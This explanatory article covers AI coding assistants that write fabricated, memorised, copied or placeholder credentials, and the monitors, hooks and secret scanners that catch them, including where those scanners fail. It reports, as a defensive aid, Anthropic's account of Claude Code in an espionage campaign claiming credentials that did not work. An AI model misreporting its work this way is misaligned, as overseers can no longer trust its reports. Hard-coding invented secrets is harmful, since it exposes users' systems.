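# Fabricated credentials and unsafe code from AI assistants, and how output monitoring detects them

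## How code assistants produce text and where a monitor can check it

An AI coding assistant is a language model that writes code for a developer. It may complete the line under the cursor, answer questions in a chat window, or work as an agent, editing files and running commands over many steps without a person typing each one. GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Most of what they write is ordinary code, but some of it contains an access key that no provider issued, a real key that belongs to a stranger, the name of a software package that does not exist, or a flaw that an attacker could use. A monitor is software that reads the assistant's output while the assistant is in use and can warn the developer, block the output or alter it. How much a monitor can catch depends on how the assistant generates the text and at what stage the monitor reads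 it.

### From tokens to a finished key

In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave a model a few lines of code from a Python web application that displays a Google map and had it continue them. The last line, `'GMAPS_API_KEY': 'AIza`, breaks off inside an API key, a string that a program sends with each request so that a service such as Google Maps can identify the account. An API key is one kind of credential, or secret, which is a string that grants access. Passwords and encryption keys are others, and *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) also includes OAuth credentials, which let one application act for a user at another. Developers are supposed to keep credentials out of their source code, but many type them straight in. Credentials written into the code this way are called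 "hard-coded".

The model continues the line by writing tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary that range from one character to a whole word. Most developers of code models build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text. Common words end up as one token, while rare strings stay in pieces. *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two strings of 17 tokens each. One is a line of build configuration almost 60 characters long. The other is a random-looking secret of 21 characters, and most of its characters became separate tokens, though the tokenizer did find the English word "cut" in the middle. In this field, "token" can also refer to an access token, which is a credential and unrelated to these chunks of text.

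At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far:

$$p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}; \theta)$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Training adjusts these numbers so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a high probability. After `AIza`, a well-trained model should put nearly all of the probability on letters and digits, because that is what follows `AIza` in published code.

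A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same unfinished line can end in a different key each time. The operator can make the probabilities more or less even with a setting called temperature, $T$. The procedure raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so sampling picks the most likely token more often. Nie and colleagues used beam search, which extends several partial strings at once (five, in their case) and keeps the one with the highest overall score.

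A Google key has 35 characters after its prefix, so the generation loop runs at most a few dozen times before the model closes the quotation mark. Nothing contacts Google during this process. The model may have reproduced a key from its training data or assembled one that never existed, and a reader cannot tell which by looking at it. GitHub (2023), the code-hosting company that sells Copilot, showed examples of such output and warned that Copilot can produce novel keys and passwords by mimicking patterns in data, and that these strings may not be usable.

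Code assistants generate package names in the same loop. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that other programs can use. Developers download packages from public indexes called package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can publish under an unclaimed name. An install command such as `pip install requests` downloads whatever the registry holds under that name to the developer's machine, and installing it can run the package's code. A wrong name in such a command therefore matters more than a typing error elsewhere in a program, which would usually just cause a crash.

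### Where a monitor can step in

A monitor can first check the output while the model is still decoding. It has the prompt, the output up to the latest token, and whatever else the model's operator exposes. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) sorts monitors by that access into those that use only the text, those that also use the token probabilities, and those that read the network's internal state. Stopping the output at this stage prevents the most harm, because the monitor can halt a key after ten characters, before anyone has a usable one.

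It is hard to judge a program from only part of it. Xie and colleagues took known bad outputs, cut them off after 25%, 50% and 75% of their length, and had three people assess the fragments. From the first quarter, the assessors recognised about 88% of the untruthful answers to general questions but only 8% of the bad programs. From the first three quarters, they recognised only 15% of the bad programs. The samples were small and came from LLaMA and CodeLLaMA, which are 2023 models, and a "bad" program meant one that failed its tests, not necessarily an insecure one. The result probably overstates the difficulty of detecting credentials, because a hard-coded key is visible on a single line, while an error in an algorithm may not appear until the last statement.

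GitHub built on roughly this idea in 2023, with a Copilot filter that uses language models to approximate static analysis (the examination of code without running it). The filter looks for hard-coded credentials and for two common flaws, SQL injection and path injection, which let an attacker insert database commands or file locations. According to GitHub, it works on incomplete fragments and replaces a blocked suggestion with another. The company published no error rates with the announcement, so the filter's accuracy on fragments is unclear. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) handles partial text more deliberately, but it covers harmful language in general, not code. Its researchers object that existing products apply classifiers trained on complete answers to fragments as if they were complete. They labelled 29,000 prompt-response pairs token by token and trained a monitor that judges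 each new token as it arrives.

A monitor can next check the output just before the editor displays it. GitHub's *Application card* describes the steps for Copilot's inline suggestions. The editor extension collects the code around the cursor and snippets from other open tabs, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns a suggestion, content filters check it for insecure code among other things, and the editor shows what is left. The suggestion enters the file only if the developer accepts it. A monitor that runs before display can check the entire suggestion and block it before the developer sees it.

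Chat answers are harder to check because they appear on the screen while the model is still writing. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models through a service named Bedrock, and its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for filtering their output. In synchronous mode, the filter scans each chunk of text before releasing it, which delays the answer. In asynchronous mode, the text goes out at once and the scan runs in the background, so the user may read harmful content before the filter blocks the chunks that follow. Bedrock cannot mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode, presumably because the text may already be on the screen when the scan finds it, so only synchronous mode is much use for protecting credentials.

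Chunk size also affects whether a monitor can detect a key. The default in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is a check every 50 characters. A complete Google key is 39 characters long and can easily be split between two chunks. A monitor that reads each chunk on its own would then get two parts, neither of which has the form of a key.

A monitor can also check an agent's output just before the agent acts. Agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or fetch a page. Claude Code lets users attach their own scripts, called hooks, that run at fixed moments, and Anthropic's documentation describes a hook that runs before a tool call and can block it. An example script in the documentation reads the command the agent is about to run and blocks it if it contains `rm -rf`, the Unix command to delete a folder and everything in it without asking. A similar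 script could hold an install command until it has looked up the package.

The monitor has the exact command here, which is better evidence than a suggestion that the developer may never use. It can prevent the deletion or the installation. This is the last chance to block an installation, since the package's code may run immediately. But the monitor may not have the code that the command will run. A script that searches for `rm -rf` will allow `python cleanup.py`, whatever the agent has written in that file. The hook also doesn't fire when a developer copies a command from a chat window into a terminal.

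The last of the four points where a monitor can check code is before it enters a repository, the shared store for a team's code and its change history. A developer records a change as a commit and often proposes it to colleagues as a pull request, which someone reviews before merging. Push protection, which GitHub describes in *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot*, blocks commits that contain credentials, regardless of who wrote them.

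Copilot's cloud agent works on its own branch, and its code is checked more fully before it completes a pull request. GitHub analyzes the new code with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, scans it for secrets, and checks newly added packages against a database of security advisories for known malware and serious vulnerabilities. The agent tries to fix any problems these checks find, and a human must still review and merge the result. In June 2026, GitHub extended the same checks to outside agents, including Claude and Codex, and turned them on by default (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). GitHub says the checks have stopped "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025, but it doesn't report how many changes it inspected or how many problems the checks missed.

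A monitor at this stage can read more than at any earlier one because it sees the complete change in the files it belongs to. It is therefore better placed to catch flaws that appear only when one function calls another. It can keep insecure code out of the product and keys out of the shared history, where colleagues, or strangers if the repository is public, would find them. However, it cannot undo a command that the agent has already run. The advisory lookup will also normally miss a package name that nobody has registered, because no advisory will exist for it.

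### Three ways to flag an output

A monitor needs a rule for what to flag, wherever it sits. The simplest rule is to flag output that matches a known pattern of bad output. For example, Chen and colleagues give the form of a Google key as `AIza[0-9A-Za-z-_]{35}`, which means "AIza" followed by 35 letters, digits, hyphens or underscores. A match shows that the string has the form of a key, but not whether Google ever issued it.

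In a reference check, the monitor looks up part of the output in an outside record, such as a package name in the registry or a key at the provider's login service. This can establish whether the package exists or the key works at that moment, if there is a record and the monitor can reach it in time.

An anomaly score measures how far an output is from the norm, and the monitor flags any output whose score passes a chosen threshold. The score can be based on the string itself, as with character entropy (how random the characters look), or on the model's predictions, as with predictive entropy (how unsure the model was of the next token).

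### Counting a monitor's errors

Each of these rules flags some harmless outputs and misses some bad ones. *Rare Not Random*, a blog post by the maintainer of the secret scanner Betterleaks, reports real counts from running the scanner on CredData, a collection of strings from real code repositories labeled as credentials or non-credentials.

| | Credential | Not a credential | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
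| Flagged | 10,796 | 1,031 | 11,827 |
| Not flagged | 1,578 | 42,572 | 44,150 |
| Total | 12,374 | 43,603 | 55,977 |

Recall is the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags. The scanner flagged 10,796 of the 12,374 credentials, a recall of 87.2%.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags: 1,031 of 43,603, or 2.4%.

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, here 10,796 of 11,827, or 91.3%. People often confuse it with the false positive rate, but the two can differ greatly because precision divides by the number of flagged outputs, while the false positive rate divides by the number of harmless ones.

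The base rate is the share of all outputs that are bad, whether or not the monitor flags them. In this collection, it is 12,374 of 55,977, or 22.1%.

The counts are good enough to illustrate the definitions, but they should not be used to predict results on an assistant's output. The maintainer could not get CredData's own scoring script to work and had Claude write a replacement, and he suspects that some of the labels are wrong. More importantly, the strings come from repositories rather than a model's output, and a collection assembled to test secret scanners is bound to contain many secrets. In everyday assistant output, credentials are presumably much rarer than one string in five, and a lower base rate reduces precision even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

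## Four kinds of credential in generated code

The labels in CredData separate credentials from other strings. For text that a model has written, a developer also needs to know where the string came from. Suppose an assistant completes the line `GMAPS_API_KEY = "AIza` with 35 more characters and a closing quotation mark. The key may be fabricated, meaning the model made it up and Google never issued it. It may be memorised, meaning the model reproduced a stranger's real key from its training data. It may be copied from the user's own files or conversation. Or it may be a placeholder, a dummy value that the developer is supposed to replace.

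Most placeholders are easy to recognise, like `YOUR_API_KEY`. But software documentation also includes sample keys in the same format as real ones, and models reproduce those too. All four kinds can therefore have the same prefix, length and alphabet, so a monitor needs evidence from outside the string. It can search the prompt for the same string to identify a copied key. It can also check with Google whether the key works, but a key that doesn't work may be fabricated or revoked. Only a search of the training data can confirm that a key was memorised, and hardly anyone outside the model's developer can do that.

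### Where the keys come from and what harm they do

Models memorise some keys more readily than others. Nie and colleagues review earlier research which found that memorisation increases with model size, prompt length and how often a string appears in the training data. A user who receives a stranger's working key can run up charges on the stranger's account or read the data the key protects. The owner has usually exposed the key already by publishing it in code, so the assistant mainly spreads an existing leak to people who weren't looking for leaked keys.

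*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023), by Huang and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to extract such keys from a commercial assistant. The researchers took public code files that contained keys, removed the keys and had GitHub Copilot fill the gaps. Their 900 prompts covered 18 types of key. Copilot produced 2,702 strings in the correct format, and the researchers found 200 of these, or 7.4%, on GitHub. A match shows that somebody published the string, but not that it still gave access to an account. The only two keys in the study that a live service accepted were placeholders, published as examples in the documentation of Stripe, a payment company.

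The study doesn't establish that the other 2,502 strings were fabricated. The model may have memorised some of them from files that their owners deleted after its training, or from sources other than GitHub. The 200 are therefore a minimum for the memorised keys, and they describe the Copilot of 2023, before several rounds of new models and filters.

Code models still reproduce their training data. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) compared models before and after training on a particular collection of code, and counted a function as memorised only if the later model reproduced it and the earlier one did not. By this test, the models had memorised 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions almost word for word. The comparison matters for ordinary code because a competent model may write the same code without having seen that exact file. For one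 Python collection, the later model reproduced 1.6% of the functions almost word for word, but the earlier one also reproduced 1.2%. A random key doesn't need this comparison, because a model without the published key in its prompt could not match the key's 35 random characters by coincidence.

Copied keys come from the user's own files. An assistant's prompt can include text from other open files, and an agent may read a whole project, including the file where the developer keeps passwords. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025), which rates the providers of coding assistants on privacy, reports that almost none of them filter secrets out of prompts before the model receives them. The assistant can then repeat a key in a second file, a log or a command, and agents sometimes save keys in their own settings files. A copied key is probably the most dangerous of the four to the developer, because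 it is the developer's own working key and now sits where nobody thinks to check.

GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning and so has an interest in the problem, reported in 2026 that about 3.2% of AI-assisted commits leaked a secret, roughly twice the baseline rate. This is a correlation, and people who use agents may also start more new projects, connect them to more outside services and have less experience. The figure also doesn't separate keys that the assistant wrote from keys that the developer pasted in, so it can't show how much of the difference the assistants caused.

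A placeholder is harmless if somebody replaces it. The main problem it causes for a monitor is false alarms. A fabricated provider key fails the first time the program contacts the service, which wastes the developer's time but exposes nobody's account. It can also lead a security team to search for an owner who doesn't exist.

### How a model comes to invent a key

A model learns the form of a key very differently from its body. The form is the prefix, the length and the permitted characters. These are the same in every key, so a model can learn them from public code and apply them in any new file. The body is the 35 characters after the prefix, which Google presumably generates at random, so other people's keys don't help a model predict it. With 64 permitted characters, there are $64^{35}$, or about $10^{63}$, possible bodies, and the best possible prediction for an unseen key gives each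 permitted character a probability of 1/64 at each position. A model can do better only for a key it memorized in training.

When the model reaches the place where a key belongs, it can do three things.

1. It can recall. If the surrounding code resembles a file from training and the model has stored that file's key, the probability concentrates on the stored characters. (Nie and colleagues found that real keys usually get higher token probabilities than invented ones, which could serve as a warning sign.)
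2. It can invent. If no stored key fits, the probability spreads over many letters and digits, but the decoding procedure still has to pick one at every step. The result has the right form because the model learned the form, and a meaningless body because there was nothing to learn.
3. It can decline, by writing `YOUR_API_KEY` or a line that reads the key from an environment variable, a setting that the developer keeps outside the source code.

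If a model is going to decline to write a key, it has to do so before a prefix such as `AIza` appears, because few files in the training data would follow that prefix with anything but a key. Extraction experiments start from code that once held a real key. When Nie and colleagues compared real and invented keys, they left the prefix in the prompt and set the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, so the model couldn't write a placeholder. Such experiments measure what somebody can extract from a model by trying, not how often a developer receives an invented key in ordinary work.

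### The argument from facts seen only once

Two theoretical papers argue that some invention is unavoidable after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use these premises:

1. The training text contains no false statements, and each document holds at most one fact. This is generous to the model, since errors can't come from bad data.
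2. The facts are arbitrary, so that no rule lets anyone work out one from the others. Their example is what a particular person had for lunch, where, when and why.
3. For every true statement of this type, there are vastly more false ones that are just as plausible.
4. No unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the average unseen statement.
5. The model is calibrated. If it generates certain statements with probability $z$, then those statements make up, on average, a share $z$ of natural text.

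The rest follows from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Take a sample, count the items that appear exactly once, and divide by the size of the sample. The result approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of 100 sampled facts appeared once, then about a fifth of fresh text will state facts that the sample lacks. A calibrated model must produce unseen statements about as often, because natural text contains them that often. But the model cannot know which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that fifth will be false. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets, their simplest bound is

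$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of training documents. The bound gives no statistical reason for a model to get wrong what it has seen many times.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". They first turn writing into a yes-or-no question: is this string valid? Any language model can serve as a judge, by accepting a string if the model's probability for it is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. They test this judge on a mixture of valid strings and random errors, half and half. Without prompts, the model's error rate in writing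 then satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid strings, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small because, if $\delta$ were large, the model could improve its predictions by scaling some probabilities up or down, and training would normally find that improvement.

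For keys, this means a calibrated model that writes unseen keys and never declines will get practically all of them wrong. Any judge shown an unseen key that Google issued and a random string of the same form can do no better than guess, so its error rate is one half, and twice that is one. The model has to invent keys because real ones look like random strings, which is also why nobody can spot the invented ones by reading them.

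For arbitrary facts with a single correct answer per prompt, Kalai and colleagues also give a bound in terms of facts seen once:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The singleton rate, $s$, is the share of the $N$ training examples whose prompt appears exactly once with a real answer, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (a model fresh from pretraining) is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

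### Whether the argument carries over to keys

Keys satisfy some of the premises better than birthdays do. Issuers make keys as arbitrary as they can, and a Google key has about $10^{63}$ possible wrong answers, compared with 364 for a birthday, so the term $2/m$ in the last formula becomes negligible.

The premise about facts seen once is harder to check. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) provides some evidence, though despite the title, Leon did not have access to DeepSeek's training data. He works for Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog, and he ran the scanner on the 2.67 billion pages in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. He counted only secrets that authenticated with their service, and found 11,908 of them on 2.76 million pages. Of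 these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times.

That leaves about 4,400 secrets on a single page each. The theorem's singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by all appearances, which is at most 0.16% here. With 2.76 million examples, the logarithmic term subtracts about 7.5 percentage points, so the bound falls below zero and provides no guarantee.

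This rough calculation probably understates the singletons. Leon writes that the archive holds far more strings that look like secrets but fail verification, and a model learns from those in the same way. Model developers also remove duplicated text before training. It is also unclear what should count as one fact, since the WalkScore key appeared on 1,871 subdomains, which could be one prompt or 1,871. The theory explains why a model would invent keys, but these figures don't support any particular rate.

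A bigger mismatch is that the key a developer needs for a new project isn't in any training text, so the model can't recall it. The model may instead recall a stranger's key, which the theorem would count as a correct answer but which is worse for security than an invented one. A model that memorised its training data perfectly would hallucinate less but leak more real keys. The only good outcome for the developer is that the model declines to supply a key.

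### Teaching a model to decline

Calibration also means that a base model declines about as often as public code does in the same place. But developers post-train a base model before shipping it, adjusting it with selected examples and rewards, and neither paper's results rule out teaching it to write placeholders or environment variables. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their example is a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a program never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated. Kalai and Vempala also expect post-training to reduce both hallucination and calibration.

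This objection is correct, and it is stronger for keys than for most facts. "I don't know" doesn't help a user who asks for a birthday, but code that calls Google Maps is better if it reads the key from an environment variable than if it has any key in the source.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the fabrications of finished assistants to the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses scores higher. They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer lose $t/(1-t)$ points, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $t$. Giving no credit for admitting ignorance explains little about made-up provider keys, because an invented Google key has no real chance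 of being right and fails any test that contacts Google. It may explain more about passwords that the program itself defines, because if a model makes up a database password and writes it wherever the program needs it, the database starts and the tests pass.

There is little public evidence on how well post-training has worked. In *LLMs are Teaching Developers to Hardcode API Keys*, Leon (2024) asked a set of popular models for code to send a message with Slack's Python library and to charge one dollar with Stripe's. Most of the models hard-coded the credential, even though Slack's documentation recommends environment variables. The newest models did best.

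The same model also gave different results within GitHub Copilot, where GPT-4o used environment variables in the editing view but hard-coded the credential in the chat view. A filter recognised the hard-coded credential in the chat, but the editor only added a small line that read "1 vulnerability", which Leon overlooked the first ten times. The tests covered only two requests and used models from late 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often current assistants hard-code credentials. They suggest, however, that the product around a model affects whether it declines to do so. The results also concern where a key goes more than what kind of key it is. Even a harmless placeholder in the source code can lead a developer to paste the real key over it.

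### Invented passwords that become real

Unlike the fabricated credentials discussed so far, a made-up database password or signing key can work. An application uses a signing key to prove that it issued a login token. A made-up Google key fails because Google decides which keys are valid, but an application accepts whatever password or signing key its developer has configured. If the assistant makes up that value and the developer deploys the program, the made-up value grants access.

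*Vibe Password Generation*, a 2026 study by the security company Irregular, tested how strong such invented passwords are. The researchers sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The passwords looked strong, with about 16 mixed letters, digits and symbols, and standard calculators rated one at around 100 bits, or $2^{100}$ guesses. But the 50 runs produced only 30 different passwords, and one came up 18 times. An attacker who knew which model had chosen the password could try that one first and would be right more than a third of the time.

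GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also showed strong patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with "v". Sampling Claude at its maximum temperature of 1.0 changed little, and the most common password still appeared twice in ten runs. TechSpot quotes the company's conclusion that neither prompting nor temperature can fix the problem. That is true of passwords the model writes token by token, but an agent can avoid the problem by running an ordinary random generator with one command.

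Agents don't always run the generator. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran it when asked to "generate" a password, but made up a password itself when asked to "suggest" one. With some agents, asking for a "secure" database server led to a properly random password, while asking for a database server and then a root user could lead to an invented one. A developer who never mentioned passwords may not know that the agent chose any.

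One of Irregular's examples is hard to classify. An agent wrote a small web service that reads its API key from an environment variable, as good practice requires, but falls back on an invented key if the variable is missing. The invented key is harmless if the developer sets the variable, but if the developer forgets, anyone who has read the source code can use the service.

A researcher at the web security company Invicti reviewed a few dozen AI-built web apps by hand and noticed that each model seemed to reuse its own set of secrets. The repeated values include `supersecretkey`, `supersecretjwt` and `your-secret-key-change-in-production`. If an application kept one of these as its signing key, an attacker who tried it could forge a login token for any user. Invicti sells scanners for such flaws, and its sample is too small to estimate a rate, but the pattern matches Irregular's.

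The last of those values is worded as a placeholder, but it becomes a live key in any application whose developer leaves it unchanged. `supersecretkey` could be taken for a placeholder, an invention or a string the model picked up from training data. It would fail the test that Meeus and colleagues use for memorisation, because a model would probably write it without having seen any one particular file.

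The four categories still apply in these cases if they describe only where a string came from. Whether the string grants access is a separate property, and it can change after the assistant has finished. An invented password is still fabricated after it starts working on a running server. A monitor that tests the password when it is written will miss this, because the server doesn't exist yet. A better monitor flags any password written directly into a configuration file, whatever its origin.

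### Credentials that an agent claims to have obtained

Agents can also make false claims about credentials when they report on their own work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign in which a group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work.

An agent can make such a claim without fabricating a credential. It may have made up a password, but it may also have found a real one that the owner had since changed (a copied credential that is no longer live) or mistaken a sample value in a configuration file for a real login. It may even have reported success without producing any string. The four kinds classify the string itself, and an agent can make a false statement about a string of any kind.

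The same can happen in ordinary development, when an agent reports that it has created a key and confirmed that it works. A scanner that searches for strings formatted like keys could not check that claim, and if the report contained no key, the scanner would have nothing to flag. The monitor would have to compare the claim with the agent's tool-call log to see whether a login took place and what the service returned.

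## Finding credentials in generated text

A monitor can look for credentials in five main ways. It can compare each string with the formats that providers use, measure how random the string looks, check the code around it, pass it to a trained classifier, or try it on the provider's service. Most secret scanners combine several of these methods. Published tests most often include gitleaks and TruffleHog, open-source scanners that developers mainly run on code repositories.

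### Provider-specific patterns

Checking text against a pattern such as the one for Google keys takes a fraction of a second and needs no network connection. A match shows the developer which provider to contact, but not whether the key is real. Passwords have no fixed form, so these patterns miss them.

Pattern-based scanners also miss some keys that do have a fixed form. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from a scanner's own patterns and placed them in twelve settings, such as a quoted assignment, a configuration file and a web address. Most of the failures came from how a pattern determines where a key ends.

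Many patterns end with `\b`, which matches only at a "word boundary", the point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. If a Google key ends in a hyphen and a quotation mark follows, the pattern fails because neither character is a letter, digit or underscore. In Mishra's scanner, the rules for Google and for SendGrid, an email service, therefore missed every key that ended in a hyphen, which is one key in 64 if providers choose the characters at random. The scanner's backup test for random-looking strings still caught the Google keys, but reported them at a lower severity. The scanner didn't report the SendGrid keys at all, because they contain dots, which the backup test didn't allow.

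Gitleaks has a different fault. In version 8.21.2, many of its rules accept a key only if the next character is on a short list, which includes quotation marks, spaces and semicolons but not commas, closing brackets or ampersands. Mishra found that this affected six of the nine credential types that gitleaks detected. Keys inside quotation marks are mostly unaffected, because a quotation mark follows them, but gitleaks can miss a key in a web address such as `?key=SECRET&next=1`, where an ampersand follows it.

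The developers' tests hadn't revealed either fault because their examples always put the key in the usual place. Mishra's first fix solved the hyphen problem but stopped the Google and SendGrid rules from matching a key followed by a hyphen.

TruffleHog handled endings correctly, but it recognised only six of the ten credential types when each key was alone in a file. It always reported an AWS access key when the matching secret key was in the same file, but never when the access key was by itself. This is reasonable for a repository, where the two keys usually appear together, but a monitor may be reading a short completion that contains only one of them.

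Some patterns also check a credential's internal structure. A JSON Web Token (JWT), for example, is a login token with three parts, separated by dots, that hold encoded data and a signature. Gitleaks rejected made-up JWTs whose parts were random characters, so such a check can recognise a clumsy fabrication without contacting anyone. It won't recognise one that copies the structure of a real token, and a model can easily learn the encoded header that many real tokens begin with.

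A scanner can also search for exact values. IBM's *使用 AI 进行机密检测*, a guide to secret detection, describes this as scanning with a dictionary of known secrets. The method suits AI assistants unusually well because they generate the same values repeatedly. A dictionary containing `supersecretkey` and the other values that Invicti kept finding in AI-built apps would catch signing keys that have no provider format, though someone would have to update it for each new model.

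### Character entropy

Character entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters. If $p_c$ is the share of the string's characters that are $c$, the entropy in bits per character is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Amazon's documentation contains the sample key `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`. Of its 20 characters, A appears three times, I, O, N and E appear twice each, and nine others appear once. Its entropy is therefore

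$$\tfrac{3}{20}\log_2\tfrac{20}{3} + 4\cdot\tfrac{2}{20}\log_2\tfrac{20}{2} + 9\cdot\tfrac{1}{20}\log_2 20 \approx 0.41 + 1.33 + 1.94 = 3.68$$

In `changeme`, the letter e appears twice and six other letters appear once:

$$\tfrac{2}{8}\log_2 4 + 6\cdot\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 = 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75$$

The sample key is harmless, but `changeme` is dangerous if a developer deploys it as a password. Any threshold low enough to flag `changeme` also flags the sample key, so no threshold classifies both correctly.

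A string's length also limits its entropy. A string of $n$ characters can score at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which it reaches when all its characters differ. For 20 characters the maximum is about 4.32 bits, so a scanner with a threshold of 4.5 would miss every 20-character AWS access key. A string needs at least 23 different characters to reach 4.5. Hexadecimal keys use only 16 symbols, so they can't exceed 4 bits at any length. The 35 random characters of a Google key average about 4.65 bits, so a threshold of 4.5 would miss some of those too.

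Lowering the entropy threshold doesn't help much with passwords. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) reports that the passwords in CredData include short secrets with an entropy below 3.5. A threshold of 3.5 would miss these and still flag Amazon's sample key.

The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so the first 20 letters of the alphabet, in order, score the full 4.32 bits. One of the false alarms in Mishra's tests on real code came from a string like this, a constant that lists the characters permitted in web addresses. The formula also doesn't compare a model's outputs with each other, so the password that Claude Opus 4.6 produced in 18 of Irregular's 50 runs looks random to a scanner that checks only one of them.

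Entropy is still useful as a second test. It can find long random keys from providers nobody has written a pattern for, and reject repetitive dummy values that fit a pattern, such as a prefix followed by a row of x's.

### Variable names and context

The code around a string often shows its purpose. A rule that looks for names like `password` or `secret` next to a quoted value will catch `db_password = "changeme"`, which provider patterns and entropy thresholds would miss.

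Mishra discovered by accident how effective a general rule for suspicious variable names can be. An early version of the tests stored each credential in a variable named `SECRET`, and the scanner detected every one. The general rule had fired each time, which hid the failures of the specific rules. The hyphen fault appeared only after Mishra renamed the variable `cfg_value`. Credentials in an assistant's code may be easier to detect for the same reason, since models tend to choose descriptive names.

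Relying on context also causes false alarms when a name suggests a credential but the value is only an example. Mishra's scanner produced ten false alarms on about 292,500 lines from four open-source projects. Six were copies of one template for a database address, with the words "username" and "password" where the real values would go, and three were passwords in documentation examples.

Passwords are harder to find in shell commands because they may appear without a variable name or quotation marks. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands, and a developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. If the rule records the exact command, the file will also contain any password in that command.

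In April 2026, the security company Lakera found credentials in 33 such files in npm packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the same exposure affects other registries, including PyPI. In November, another security company, Apiiro, searched public GitHub repositories and found 104,185 copies of the file, according to iTnews. Of these, 1,122 held at least one real secret, and together they held 1,379 distinct secrets. Apiiro ran Gitleaks and TruffleHog on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215.

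| | TruffleHog flagged | TruffleHog missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks flagged | 300 | 264 | 564 |
| Gitleaks missed | 343 | 215 | 558 |
| Total | 643 | 479 | 1,122 |

Gitleaks therefore had a recall of 50.3%, and TruffleHog 57.3%. Running both would have caught 907 files, or 80.8%. The two scanners had only 300 files in common, so each caught many that the other missed.

Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, but a password after `PGPASSWORD=`, `sshpass -p` or `mysql -p` can be an ordinary word. In the command `PGPASSWORD=bluewhale psql -U admin`, for example, `bluewhale` is the password for a PostgreSQL database. It has no prefix and an entropy of only about 2.7 bits per character, so a scanner can detect it only with a rule written for that command.

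File format may have caused some of the other misses. The settings file is in JSON, which puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside a stored command. If a quotation mark came right after a key in the original command, a backslash comes right after the key in the file. Backslashes aren't among the characters that gitleaks 8.21.2 allows after a key. Mishra didn't test keys followed by a backslash, so this is only a guess.

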